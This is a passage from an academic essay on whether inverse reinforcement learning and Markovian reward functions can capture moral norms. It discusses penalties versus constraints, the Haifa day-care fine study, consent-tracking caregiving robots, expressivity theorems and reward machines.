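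The philosopher Philippa Foot tried to show that the paradox does not arise. As Scheffler reports her argument, talk of better and worse states of affairs belongs to the virtue of benevolence, which applies only within the limits set by justice. When justice forbids an act, saying that the act would produce the better outcome makes no clear sense. Scheffler objects that the paradox remains even without talk of better outcomes, because one can count violations. He also thinks that Foot's account leaves it mysterious why anyone was ever tempted by the opposing view.

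Who is right matters a good deal when deciding which norms a machine should have, but less when modeling the norms people already have. If people refuse to punish one innocent man to save five others, a model of their norms has to include that refusal, even if it is irrational.

### A penalty works like a price

Suppose a private garden lies between a street and a station. Cutting through it would save people up to 5 minutes, but nobody ever does. To describe their conduct with a reward function measured in minutes, a learner has to include a penalty $w$ for crossing. If people always take their best option, their conduct shows only that $w$ is greater than 5. Many learning methods favor small values, so suppose the learner settles on 6. A machine with that reward function is then used in a town where the shortcut saves 20 minutes. Crossing gives it a net reward of $20 - 6 = 14$, so it crosses.

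Noisy choice helps the learner, but not enough. Suppose $\beta = 1$, every trip offers a saving of exactly 5 minutes, and the learner observes 1,000 trips with no crossings.

| Penalty $w$ | Chance of 1,000 trips with no crossing | Chance of crossing to save 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | practically 0 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 96% | 99.3% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 0.7% |
| infinite | 100% | 0 |

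The recordings rule out penalties of 6 and 10 but barely distinguish a penalty of 15 from an absolute prohibition. It would take about 66,000 trips without a crossing to favor the prohibition over a penalty of 15 by 20 to 1, and nearly ten million to favor it as strongly over a penalty of 20. A single recording of someone passing up a 20-minute shortcut would be strong evidence against a penalty of 15, so the learner would gain far more from recordings of larger temptations than from more trips like these.

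Even if the people in the recordings would cross the garden to save 20 minutes, as a defender of the reward function might argue, the garden's owner would not think that the time saved determines whether they may cross. A neighbor who has permission may cross to save ten seconds, while one who lacks it may perhaps cross to escape a fire, but not to avoid a detour, however long.

A legal distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to Nozick fits this case. A property rule requires others to get the holder's consent before they infringe a claim, while a liability rule lets them go ahead without consent as long as they compensate the holder. Nozick wavers between the two. In a chapter on risk, he allows some violations of people's boundaries in return for compensation, although he also remarks that such a system uses people as means. A penalty in a reward function gives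 the owner less than either rule does, because the machine subtracts 6 from its own total and the owner gets nothing.

### The right multiplier depends on the environment

Engineers who want a machine to respect a limit often write it as a separate condition. A constrained MDP adds to an ordinary one a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

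For the garden, $c$ is 1 for each crossing and 0 otherwise, and $d = 0$ means that the machine never crosses.

A standard way to solve such a problem is to move the condition into the reward. One picks a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximizes $r - \lambda c$ with no condition attached. If there are finitely many states and actions, and some policy meets the limit, then there is a finite $\lambda$ for which any policy that solves the constrained problem is also optimal for the new reward. This seems to show that a constraint is just a penalty of the right size, which would be good news for IRL.

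The right size for the multiplier, however, depends on the environment, even when the norm is the same. In a town where the shortcut saves at most 5 minutes, any multiplier above 5 keeps the machine out of the garden, but in a town where it saves 20, the multiplier has to exceed 20. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price because it measures how much extra reward the agent could get if the limit were slightly looser.

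An example with a limit above zero shows the dependence more clearly. Suppose the owner lets a courier through on one trip in ten, and the time saved varies evenly between 0 and 5 minutes. The courier does best to use the permission only on trips where the shortcut saves more than 4.5 minutes, and a multiplier of 4.5 produces this behavior. If the courier moves to a district where the same permission applies but the savings vary evenly between 0 and 20 minutes, the right multiplier becomes 18. A courier who kept the old one would cross on 77.5% of trips.

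IRL recovers something like $r - \lambda c$, which mixes the norm with the temptations of one particular place. Someone who knew the limit could work out the multiplier for any new district, but working back from the multiplier to the limit would also require knowing what the courier had stood to gain.

### Infinite penalties, strict priority and thresholds

A large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty, so one could make the penalty infinite. Nozick considers this in a footnote, where a person gives infinite negative weight to their own violations of rights. He dismisses it as a "gimmicky" way of turning a constraint into a goal. An infinite penalty still gives the right verdicts as long as everyone knows what each act will do.

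Infinite penalties cause a problem under uncertainty, because the expected penalty for an act is the probability of a violation times the penalty, and any positive probability times infinity is infinite. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows for certain whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If killing an innocent person carries an infinite penalty, then the slightest chance that the skier is innocent rules out shooting, even if ten thousand people are in danger.

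An infinite penalty for entering the garden would also stop anyone from setting out for the station. Even a person on the public path has some tiny chance of stumbling into the garden. If every route carries such a chance, every route has an expected reward of minus infinity, and the reward function no longer ranks them.

A very large finite penalty is more practical, but its size is hard to set. Suppose the chance of stumbling is one in a million. With a penalty of a million minutes, the risk counts as one minute, and the machine behaves sensibly. With a penalty of a billion, the risk counts as 1,000 minutes, so the machine would accept a detour of more than 16 hours to avoid walking past the garden. An engineer who knows roughly how large the temptations and risks will be can choose a number that works, which is one reason penalties are common. Choosing one is much harder for a machine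 that will operate in places nobody has listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this as a general problem, in which tiny chances of breaking a very weighty constraint, or of achieving an astronomically good result, implausibly dominate every decision.

Lexical priority avoids infinite numbers by having the agent compare options by their violations first and use other goals only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. But if the agent compares expected violations, even a difference of one in a billion is not a tie, so the other goals hardly ever count.

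Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that any view of this kind has to choose among three policies toward risk, each with its own problem:

- If any chance of a violation rules out an act, then almost everything is wrong. Any act might break a promise that the person has forgotten making.
- If only certainty rules out an act, then the prohibition almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.
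- If the prohibition applies above some threshold probability, then two acts can each be permissible whatever the person does about the other, although doing both is forbidden.

Suppose the threshold is 1% and a walk along the garden's edge has a 0.6% chance of trampling the flowers. One walk is below the threshold, but two together have a chance of about 1.2%, which is above it, and a hundred have a chance of about 45%. Huemer's own example is criminal punishment. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the consequences. Each conviction may be beyond reasonable doubt, yet a court that convicts thousands of people will almost certainly punish some who are innocent, and everyone who sets up a court knows this.

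Huemer gives two objections to the proposed solution of forbidding only intentional harm, which assumes that people at least know their own intentions. The first, which he credits to Jackson and Smith, is that nobody can be completely certain even of their own intentions. The second is that someone may intend to harm a person who is only probably guilty, which again raises the question of how much probability is enough.

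A defender of thresholds could apply the limit to a whole course of action instead of to single acts, as a constrained MDP does when $d$ is 0.01. The contradiction disappears, because whether the next walk is permissible now depends on how much risk the earlier ones used up. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot capture this unless the state includes a running total of that risk. However, an optimizing agent will use its whole allowance wherever it gains the most. It may keep well away from the flowers all month and then, when the shortcut would save an hour, cross deliberately with a probability of 1%. Garden owners distinguish a deliberate crossing from a stumble, but a limit on expected violations treats them the same.

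Thresholds can also apply to what is at stake. Nozick leaves open whether constraints give way when the alternative is a "catastrophic moral horror", and many people would say that they do. For a single decision, a constraint that gives way above some gain $T$ permits exactly what a penalty of $T$ permits, so the reward function looks much better on this version of the norm. The two still differ on which gains count. People who would cross the garden to save a life would usually not accept that saving a minute each for a great many commuters also justifies crossing it. A reward function that puts everything in minutes adds these gains together, and to prevent this a designer has to separate the kinds of gain that can outweigh the norm from those that can't.

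Strict rankings raise a different problem with kinds of moral reason. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a design that gives each of several values its own reward function and ranks the values in a fixed order. They prefer it to a single reward because it at least allows for different kinds of moral reason, but they object that the order never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations keeping a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

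### What happened when day-care centers introduced a fine

Whether people themselves treat norms as prices is partly an empirical question. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied it in ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., but parents sometimes came late, so a teacher had to stay with the children. The contract mentioned no consequence for lateness.

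For four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of the fifth week, six centers, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child picked up ten or more minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centers introduced no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

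| Average late pick-ups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

If the parents' reluctance to be late had worked like a penalty in a reward function, the fine would have increased that penalty by 10 shekels, and lateness should have fallen. Instead, lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed.

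Gneezy and Rustichini explain this with social norms. Before the fine, parents saw a teacher who stayed late as doing them a kindness, which one should not exploit. The fine turned the kindness into a service with a price, and people buy as much of a service as they find convenient. To explain why lateness did not fall again after the fine was removed, they add a third norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

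Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve norms. Parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and they may have feared that the center would expel their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse was coming, and parents still believed this after the fine ended. On this account, the parents were maximizing all along and had only revised their beliefs. Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. So the study is good evidence that adding a penalty can have the opposite of its intended effect, but weaker evidence that parents' reluctance to be late had been moral.

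The finding has mixed support. A preliminary draft by Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) reports a seventh center with a fine, where late pick-ups hardly changed (6.25 a week before the fine and 6.3 during it). That center is not among the ten in the published article, which explains that the researchers left out two centers with incomplete records. Including it would lower the average during the fine from 16.4 to 14.9, still nearly twice the average before. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment in ten centers over 18 weeks. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had already often been late. When other researchers later presented the day-care case to online respondents as a story, a fine made the respondents less inclined to be late. What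 people say about an imagined fine may differ from what they do about a real one, but the effect is clearly not universal. Gneezy and Rustichini never thought it was, and expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

The reward function that best described these parents in the first four weeks would have predicted the wrong direction of change. A richer model could account for the change, for example by letting how much parents mind being late depend on whether there had ever been a fine. But someone would have to know to include that dependence, because four weeks of observations without a fine contained no evidence of it.

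### A low score and a wrong act

A Pac-Man system examined by Knoks and Slavkovik shows what can happen when a prohibition becomes a weight. In this arcade game, eating a frightened ghost normally earns 200 points, but the system's designers wanted to teach it not to eat ghosts. They used IRL on demonstrations of the desired play, which produced a weight of about −0.97 for eating ghosts. They trained one policy on the inferred rewards and another on the ordinary score, and a third component chose which policy to follow at each moment. By adjusting one setting, the designers could make Pac-Man spare the ghosts or score more points.

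Knoks and Slavkovik object that the inferred rewards mix points for playing well with penalties meant to be moral, leaving no separate moral standard for calling any move right or wrong. They want a distinct reward function for morality. Even then, a single reward would not be a prohibition, since, as they point out, wrongness does not come in degrees the way rewards do.

Their argument rules out reading the number −0.97 as "forbidden". It does not show that a graded quantity can never yield a yes-or-no verdict, and they don't claim that it does. Utilitarians have long derived such verdicts from degrees of happiness by calling an act right if no alternative produces more. But if an act is right only when it belongs to a best policy, every other act is wrong, including harmless ones that fall slightly short. In the garden case, walking to the station by a slightly slower public street would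 be wrong in the same sense as trampling the flowers. The two acts differ in how much reward they lose, but ordinary morality permits the first and not the second.

### Can any norm be rewritten as a value?

Defenders of maximizing answer all of these difficulties with a method philosophers call consequentializing. They take whatever a moral theory treats as a reason against an act and count it as something bad about the act's outcome. If done carefully, this can be applied to any moral theory to rank outcomes so that the theory permits exactly the acts with the best outcomes.

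James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), lets the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person. My ranking puts an outcome in which I punish one innocent man below an outcome in which others punish five, and yours does the same for punishment by you. Each of us can then maximize without punishing anyone. Letting the ranking vary with time as well rules out breaking a promise today to keep others tomorrow. Douglas Portmore, in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), argues that every plausible moral theory has a counterpart of this kind that agrees with it about every act in every possible situation. He regards this as an advantage because it keeps the attractive idea behind the charge of paradox, that people may always bring about the outcome they have most reason to want.

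Graham Oddie and Peter Milne went further in *Act and Value* (1991). They used a formal construction to argue that a value function shared by everyone can represent the verdicts of any coherent moral theory, if acts are ranked by the expected value of their results. If that is right, the contrast between limits and quantities may seem only a matter of notation.

Whether a ranking of outcomes can capture a rule depends on how finely the outcomes are described. Suppose a polite guest follows the rule of never taking the largest slice of cake. The guest may take the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but has to take the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. No single ranking of slices makes the medium slice acceptable in the first case and unacceptable in the second. But a ranking is easy to find if the outcomes are "eating a medium slice when a larger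 one was available" and "eating a medium slice when it was the largest", because these are different outcomes.

*Consequentialize This* (Campbell Brown, 2011) argues that a theory can be rewritten as consequentialism in a substantive sense only if it meets three conditions. The ranking must be the same for everyone. There can be no moral dilemmas in which every option is wrong, since a ranking always leaves some option at the top (at least when there are finitely many). And, roughly, the verdicts in different choices must fit together well enough for one ranking to generate them all, which Brown calls dominance. Dreier and Portmore would not accept the first condition, since their method depends on rankings that differ between people. The other two apply to them as well, unless they redescribe the outcomes, as with the cake.

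So for many norms, some value function probably gives the same verdicts. Writing one for a machine is easy. If every state offers at least one permitted action, a reward of −1 for each forbidden action and 0 for everything else makes exactly the norm-abiding policies optimal. In the garden example, where time also matters, the reward could be the minutes saved minus a penalty $M$ for crossing without permission, with $M$ larger than any possible saving.

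Such a function can exist without a learner being able to find it. Writing the reward of −1 requires first listing the forbidden actions, so the function records the norm's verdicts and gives no independent way to reach them. A learner has verdicts only for the situations it has observed, and in those situations a penalty of 15 and a penalty of $M$ give the same verdicts. The representation results give no reason to prefer either penalty for the town with the 20-minute shortcut, because they start from a complete set of verdicts that includes that town.

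The results also allow outcomes to include anything that matters morally, such as who acted, who consented, what was promised and what the alternatives were. An IRL system, however, gets a fixed list of features and looks for rewards it can sum over steps. If the list doesn't include permission, no choice of weights will make crossing acceptable with permission and unacceptable without it, so a designer has to add permission to the list.

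The rewritten theory gives punishing the innocent man a very low value because the original theory forbids it. Someone who accepts the original theory would not adjust that value on learning that the mob had grown. Nothing in a weight inferred by IRL shows whether it came from a prohibition, so the machine trades it against minutes or points like any other number in the sum.

A defender of IRL can accept all of this and have the learner consider "$M$ exceeds any possible gain" alongside the finite penalties, with permission among its features. That would be an improvement, because the machine in the second town could then consider staying out of the garden. But the new hypothesis is a constraint as defined here, a limit that holds whatever reward crossing would bring. It fits the thousand recorded trips almost exactly as well as a penalty of 15 does, so the learner's choice between them would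 depend on what it assumed before it watched anyone.

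## Duties that depend on what happened before

Whether someone may cross a garden can depend on what its owner said last week. Duties to keep a promise, repay a debt or apologize also arise from earlier events, which may leave no trace in the present scene. The rewards that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers are Markovian, so an earlier event can affect them only if the current state contains a record of it.

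### A courier in a hallway

Arnold and colleagues built a counterexample from just three states. Theirs is abstract, but one can picture a courier who works between a depot ($s_0$) and a clinic ($s_2$), with a hall ($s_1$) between them. From either end the courier can only step into the hall. In the hall there are two actions, $a_1$, which leads to the clinic, and $a_2$, which leads to the depot. Two norms apply:

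- Whoever is in the depot must be in the hall next, and in the clinic right after that.
- Whoever is in the clinic must be in the hall next, and not in the clinic right after that.

In LTL, with $\wedge$ for "and", these are

$$G\big(\text{depot} \rightarrow X(\text{hall} \wedge X\,\text{clinic})\big) \quad\text{and}\quad G\big(\text{clinic} \rightarrow X(\text{hall} \wedge X\,\neg\text{clinic})\big).$$

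A courier who starts in the depot and obeys both norms shuttles back and forth. In the hall, the right action alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$, depending on where the courier has just been, even though the state is "in the hall" both times.

Any Markovian reward on a finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. A machine with such a policy always turns the same way in the hall. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the machine breaks the norms half the time, and that a policy that chooses at random does no better.

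One half is the right figure for the situations the demonstrator meets, since half of them call for each action. On its own path, the machine does worse if it always makes the same turn. If it always turns toward the depot, it never reaches the clinic and breaks the first norm on every visit to the hall. If it always turns toward the clinic, it is wrong on every visit after the first. If it turns toward the clinic with probability $x$ each time, then in the long run it comes from the clinic on a share $x$ of its visits and is wrong on a share $x^2 + (1-x)^2$ of them. That share is smallest at $x = 0.5$, where it equals one half, so a machine with no memory can do no better in the long run than choose by coin toss.

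Some Markovian rewards, such as the zero reward, make the correct alternation optimal. But if both actions are optimal in the hall, so is every sequence of them, and the reward gives the machine no reason to alternate.

### Consent given and withdrawn

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tests a case closer to everyday morality. A robot looks after an ailing person and should give care exactly when the person wants it. The person signals what they want only now and then, so the robot has to act on the most recent signal.

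At each step the robot either gives care or doesn't. The state consists of three propositions: careGiven (the robot gave care at the previous step), consentGiven and consentWithdrawn (the person is giving that signal now). Each signal occurs with probability 0.1 per step, and the two never occur together, which leaves six possible states. The norm is

$$\begin{aligned} G\big(&(\text{consentGiven} \rightarrow ((X\,\text{careGiven})\;U\;\text{consentWithdrawn})) \\ \wedge\;&(\text{consentWithdrawn} \rightarrow ((\neg X\,\text{careGiven})\;U\;\text{consentGiven}))\big). \end{aligned}$$

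The $G$ at the front makes both lines apply at every moment. Because careGiven records the previous step, "$X\,\text{careGiven}$" means that the robot gives care now. The first line therefore requires that once the person consents, the robot gives care at every step until the person withdraws consent. The second line requires that after a withdrawal, the robot gives no care until the person consents again. So the robot can also break this norm by neglecting someone who has consented.

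The formula has two gaps. Neither line applies before the first signal, so a robot that started by giving care without consent would not violate the formula. The second gap is that "until" requires the second event to happen eventually, so if a person consented and never changed their mind, the formula would be false however well the robot behaved. This does no harm in this model because the signals keep coming. Both gaps are easy to find and repair because the norm is written out.

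In each of 500 trials, a planner that followed the formula produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps. A standard IRL program inferred a reward function from them, and the researchers ran the resulting policy for another 30 trajectories of 30 steps. In every trial, the policy took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of the steps.

Kasenberg and colleagues explain that the right action depends on the last signal, which the state does not contain once the signal has passed. This doesn't quite fit their setup, because the state does contain careGiven, so a robot that has obeyed the norm so far can use its own last act as a reminder of that signal. It gives care when the person consents, stops when the person withdraws consent, and otherwise repeats whatever it did before. From the first signal on, this policy obeys the norm perfectly and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate (2024) point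 out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every stationary deterministic policy is optimal for some Markovian reward. Here, a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with the policy would be enough.

The failure more likely arose because the program was limited to rewards that assign weights to states, not actions. In this environment, the next state depends on the robot's action and on chance, but not on the current state. Giving care therefore has the same expected future reward in every state, and so does withholding it, so a reward on states alone can only favor always giving care or never giving it (or be indifferent). Either policy is wrong about half the time, depending on how long consent lasts in a given trial, which fits the reported range.

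However, a single mistake can make the reminder wrong. If the robot gives care after a withdrawal, it will keep giving care until the next signal, which takes five steps on average. Without careGiven in the state, Kasenberg and colleagues' explanation would be correct. The robot could choose correctly on the 20% of steps with a signal but would have to guess on the rest, so it would be wrong about 40% of the time.

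### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

Counterexamples like the courier's belong to a more general theory. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine that Alice has a task in mind and designs a reward function so that Bob, who maximizes reward, will carry it out. They let the task take one of three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
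- a ranking of policies, possibly incomplete;
- a ranking of trajectories of some fixed length, possibly incomplete.

The first form is the closest to a norm, because it sorts conduct into acceptable and unacceptable without degrees. A reward function captures such a task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected total reward, from the starting state, than every unacceptable one. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have equal expected totals. Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three forms, there are environments and tasks that no Markovian reward function captures.

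One of their examples is the task of always moving in one direction on a grid, no matter which. A version with two crossings is small enough for a full proof. At each crossing a walker turns left or right, and either turn leads to the other crossing. The acceptable policies are LL (left at both) and RR (right at both), and the unacceptable ones are LR and RL.

Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first crossing, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ those at the second. The walker starts at the first crossing and returns to it every second step, so its rewards count with total weight $w_1 = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots$, and those at the second crossing with $w_2 = \gamma + \gamma^3 + \dots$ (for $\gamma$ below 1). The four policies are then worth

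$$\begin{aligned} V(LL) &= w_1 l_1 + w_2 l_2, & V(RR) &= w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2, \\ V(LR) &= w_1 l_1 + w_2 r_2, & V(RL) &= w_1 r_1 + w_2 l_2. \end{aligned}$$

Adding up each row gives the same sum:

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL).$$

If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. So no choice of the four rewards captures the task. Abel and colleagues use an equivalent task, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states, and show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't change this result.

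Under the norm of treating like cases alike, the right decision depends on earlier ones. Suppose an official deals with two applicants in turn and may be strict or lenient, but must apply the same standard to both. A Markovian reward can favor strictness with both applicants or leniency with both, but it cannot rank both consistent policies above both inconsistent ones. An IRL system that watched a strict official could learn a reward for strictness and imitate the official perfectly. But it would not learn that leniency toward both applicants would have been equally acceptable, while leniency toward only one would have been unacceptable.

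Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every case, no Markovian reward captured some of the sets, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, as in the earlier example of the courier's penalty for crossing the garden.

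Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, under which the reward function has to rank all policies as the task does. Their reason is that a learning system rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so it matters how the reward ranks the policies the system might find. They examine three classes of task.

The first kind of task has several objectives. A single Markovian reward can express such a task only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes giving one objective strict priority over another and maximizing one objective subject to a minimum on another. Side constraints most naturally take these two forms. It also excludes making the worst-off objective as good as possible. For example, someone who hands out treats one at a time, and wants the child with fewer to have as many as possible, has to remember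 who has had more.

The second class involves risk aversion. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already gained. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse attitudes toward the total of another reward.

They call tasks in the third class modal, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Someone who knows a particular environment in detail can work out which states allow a return and write an ordinary reward function with the same effect there. No single reward function does this in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no difference. Consent is partly modal too. A caregiving robot should stop when the person withdraws consent, but it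 should also never leave the person unable to withdraw it, for instance by moving the call button out of reach.

### When a reward function is enough

Reinforcement learning often relies on what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which assumptions make it true. They begin with preferences between whole histories, and between lotteries that yield one history or another. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

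- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the first is at least as good as the second and the second as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

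If preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function $u$ on histories whose expected value matches them. A reward function follows at once. The reward for taking step $t$ after history $h$ is the utility that the step adds:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

The caregiving robot might receive a reward of +1 for a step of care if the last signal was consent, and -1 if the last signal withdrew consent. Like an ordinary reward function, this assigns a number to each step, but the number depends on what happened before.

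To get a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It amounts to requiring that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary with the step. Under this axiom, an earlier event can add a fixed amount to the total and make everything after it count for less. It cannot reverse which of two continuations is better. Yet that is just what a withdrawal of consent does, since care is better than no care after the person consents and worse after the person withdraws. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a Markovian reward, in this sense, if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The two-crossings task violates the fifth in the same way, because an earlier left turn makes a later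 left turn the right one.

Norms can also conflict with the first four axioms. In the earlier example, the courier may cross the garden on one trip in ten. Crossing every time breaks the rule, so it ranks below never crossing. Independence then requires a one-in-ten chance of crossing to rank below never crossing too. But the courier is allowed to cross that often, and doing so saves time, so it ranks higher. More generally, Bowling and colleagues show that constrained MDPs can violate both independence and continuity. A defender of the axioms might reply that the norm concerns single crossings and that an average expresses it poorly. That reply is plausible for gardens but less plausible for a quota.

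These results refute the fairly narrow claim that, for any norm and any given description of states, some Markovian reward captures the norm. They don't rule out rewards that depend on history, which exist whenever preferences satisfy the first four axioms, or Markovian rewards on a richer description of states. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare reward functions to expressions in a language, with numbers that mean nothing until someone specifies which preferences they stand for. In those terms, the theorems show that the language of Markovian rewards on a given description of states is too limited to express some preferences. They don't settle whether a learner could manage with a richer language.

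### Adding memory to the state

The obvious reply to the counterexamples is to add the missing fact to the state. In the hallway example, adding "came from the clinic" is enough to make the courier's correct action depend only on the current state. For the robot, recording the last signal is enough.

Kasenberg and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that it works for their example. But they reply that when a machine still has to learn the norms, neither it nor its designers know which facts to add. They think a defender of IRL must therefore assume at least one of three things.

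One assumption is that the designers will foresee every morally relevant fact about the past. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that knowing this about an unknown norm "is virtually equivalent to knowing the norm", which would make IRL unnecessary. Another assumption is that the state will include everything that could matter. Only the entire history is sure to do that, but a machine whose state is its entire history is never in the same state twice, so it cannot apply what it learned in one situation to another. Even 30 steps of the caregiving example allow about $2 \times 10^{23}$ histories ($6^{30}$), of which 30 demonstrations cover at most 30. The remaining assumption is that the machine can work out what to remember. Kasenberg and colleagues agree that this would solve the problem, and note that norm inference does it, because a candidate formula determines which parts of the past to track.

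Their answer to the first assumption goes too far, because even after a designer decides to store the last signal, IRL is still needed to infer what the robot should do with it. The robot might follow any of four simple rules: give care after consent only, after withdrawal only, after either, or after neither. The demonstrations are the evidence for which rule is right. A designer can also store a fact merely because they suspect it matters. Hospitals already record consent and shops print receipts, so existing records are a good guide to which past events people care about.

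This guide covers only what people have thought to record. Each added yes-or-no fact can also double the number of states, so twenty can multiply it by more than a million, and the demonstrations then have to cover far more situations. The reply therefore works well for a robot with a narrow job and well-understood duties, but it is much weaker for a machine that is supposed to learn whatever norms people turn out to have.

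Norm inference also requires work from designers. The formula for consent uses the proposition consentGiven, so someone has to build a system that recognizes when consent is given. Kasenberg and colleagues concede this and add that IRL usually needs such features too. With formulas, a designer only has to supply terms for what is happening at a given moment, because the temporal operators can combine them into conditions on the past. A designer using standard IRL must also decide which past events to keep.

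### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps rewards but makes the memory explicit. It is a small diagram of nodes. Events move the machine from one node to another, and the reward depends on the current node. The caregiving robot needs only two nodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives two other tasks that need such memory: bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it, and serving food only if the server's hands have been washed since they last got dirty.

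| Node | Changes when | Reward for care | Reward for no care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent in force | The person withdraws consent | 1 | −1 |
| Consent not in force | The person gives consent | −1 | 1 |

If the machine starts in the second node, it also covers the time before the first signal, which the LTL formula left out. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) explains that the reward is Markovian in the pair of environment state and node, though not in the environment's state alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore use this reward, which *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) names as a main attraction of the approach.

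Someone still has to supply the nodes, or a learner has to find them. Many methods find them by observing rewards, but IRL has no rewards to observe. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) showed in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* how to find them from behavior alone. If an agent acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. In the hallway, for example, the courier goes to the clinic after one history and to the depot after another, so the two histories cannot lead to the same node. The method collects all such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find the smallest diagram in which the two histories in each pair lead to different nodes. It then applies ordinary IRL to the combined states and nodes to find the rewards.

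Shehab and colleagues prove that the method recovers a machine that produces the same behavior as the true one, provided that the learner knows how the agent acts after every history up to a certain length. A length of $|S|\,u^2$ is sufficient, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $u$ is an upper limit on the number of nodes. They tested a robot that patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. With four nodes, the formula gives a length of 256, but histories of length 6 determined everything about the machine except the names of its nodes.

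That version still needed a designer to label the cells by room. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), Shehab and colleagues removed this requirement, so the learner must infer which cells count as the same kind of place. In one test, a warehouse robot went back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. The learner recovered the correct machine and correctly gave the danger zone its own label. So, at least in small worlds, a machine can discover from conduct what to remember and which features of a place matter, without anyone knowing the norm beforehand.

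The method needs far more data than watching people would provide. It assumes that the learner knows the probability of each action after every history up to the required length, although Shehab and colleagues expect that one could estimate these probabilities from recordings. On the patrol task, histories of length 9 yielded 414 million pairs to keep apart, taking up about 25 gigabytes. A second version chooses which histories to ask about and needed fewer than 300,000 pairs. But this goes beyond passive observation, and with people it would mean interviewing them or staging the events. *FORM* (2025), which learns reward machines by another method, also warns that learning soon becomes infeasible as the number of nodes and events grows.

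Recurrent neural networks, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next, might scale better. Kasenberg and colleagues mention them as a possible source of learned memory, but doubt that a memory nobody can interpret is suitable for ethics. A reward machine is easier to inspect, though its nodes are unlabeled and someone has to work out which one stands for "consent in force". Its rewards are also still finite, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty for breaking a norm, as it could with the garden penalty.

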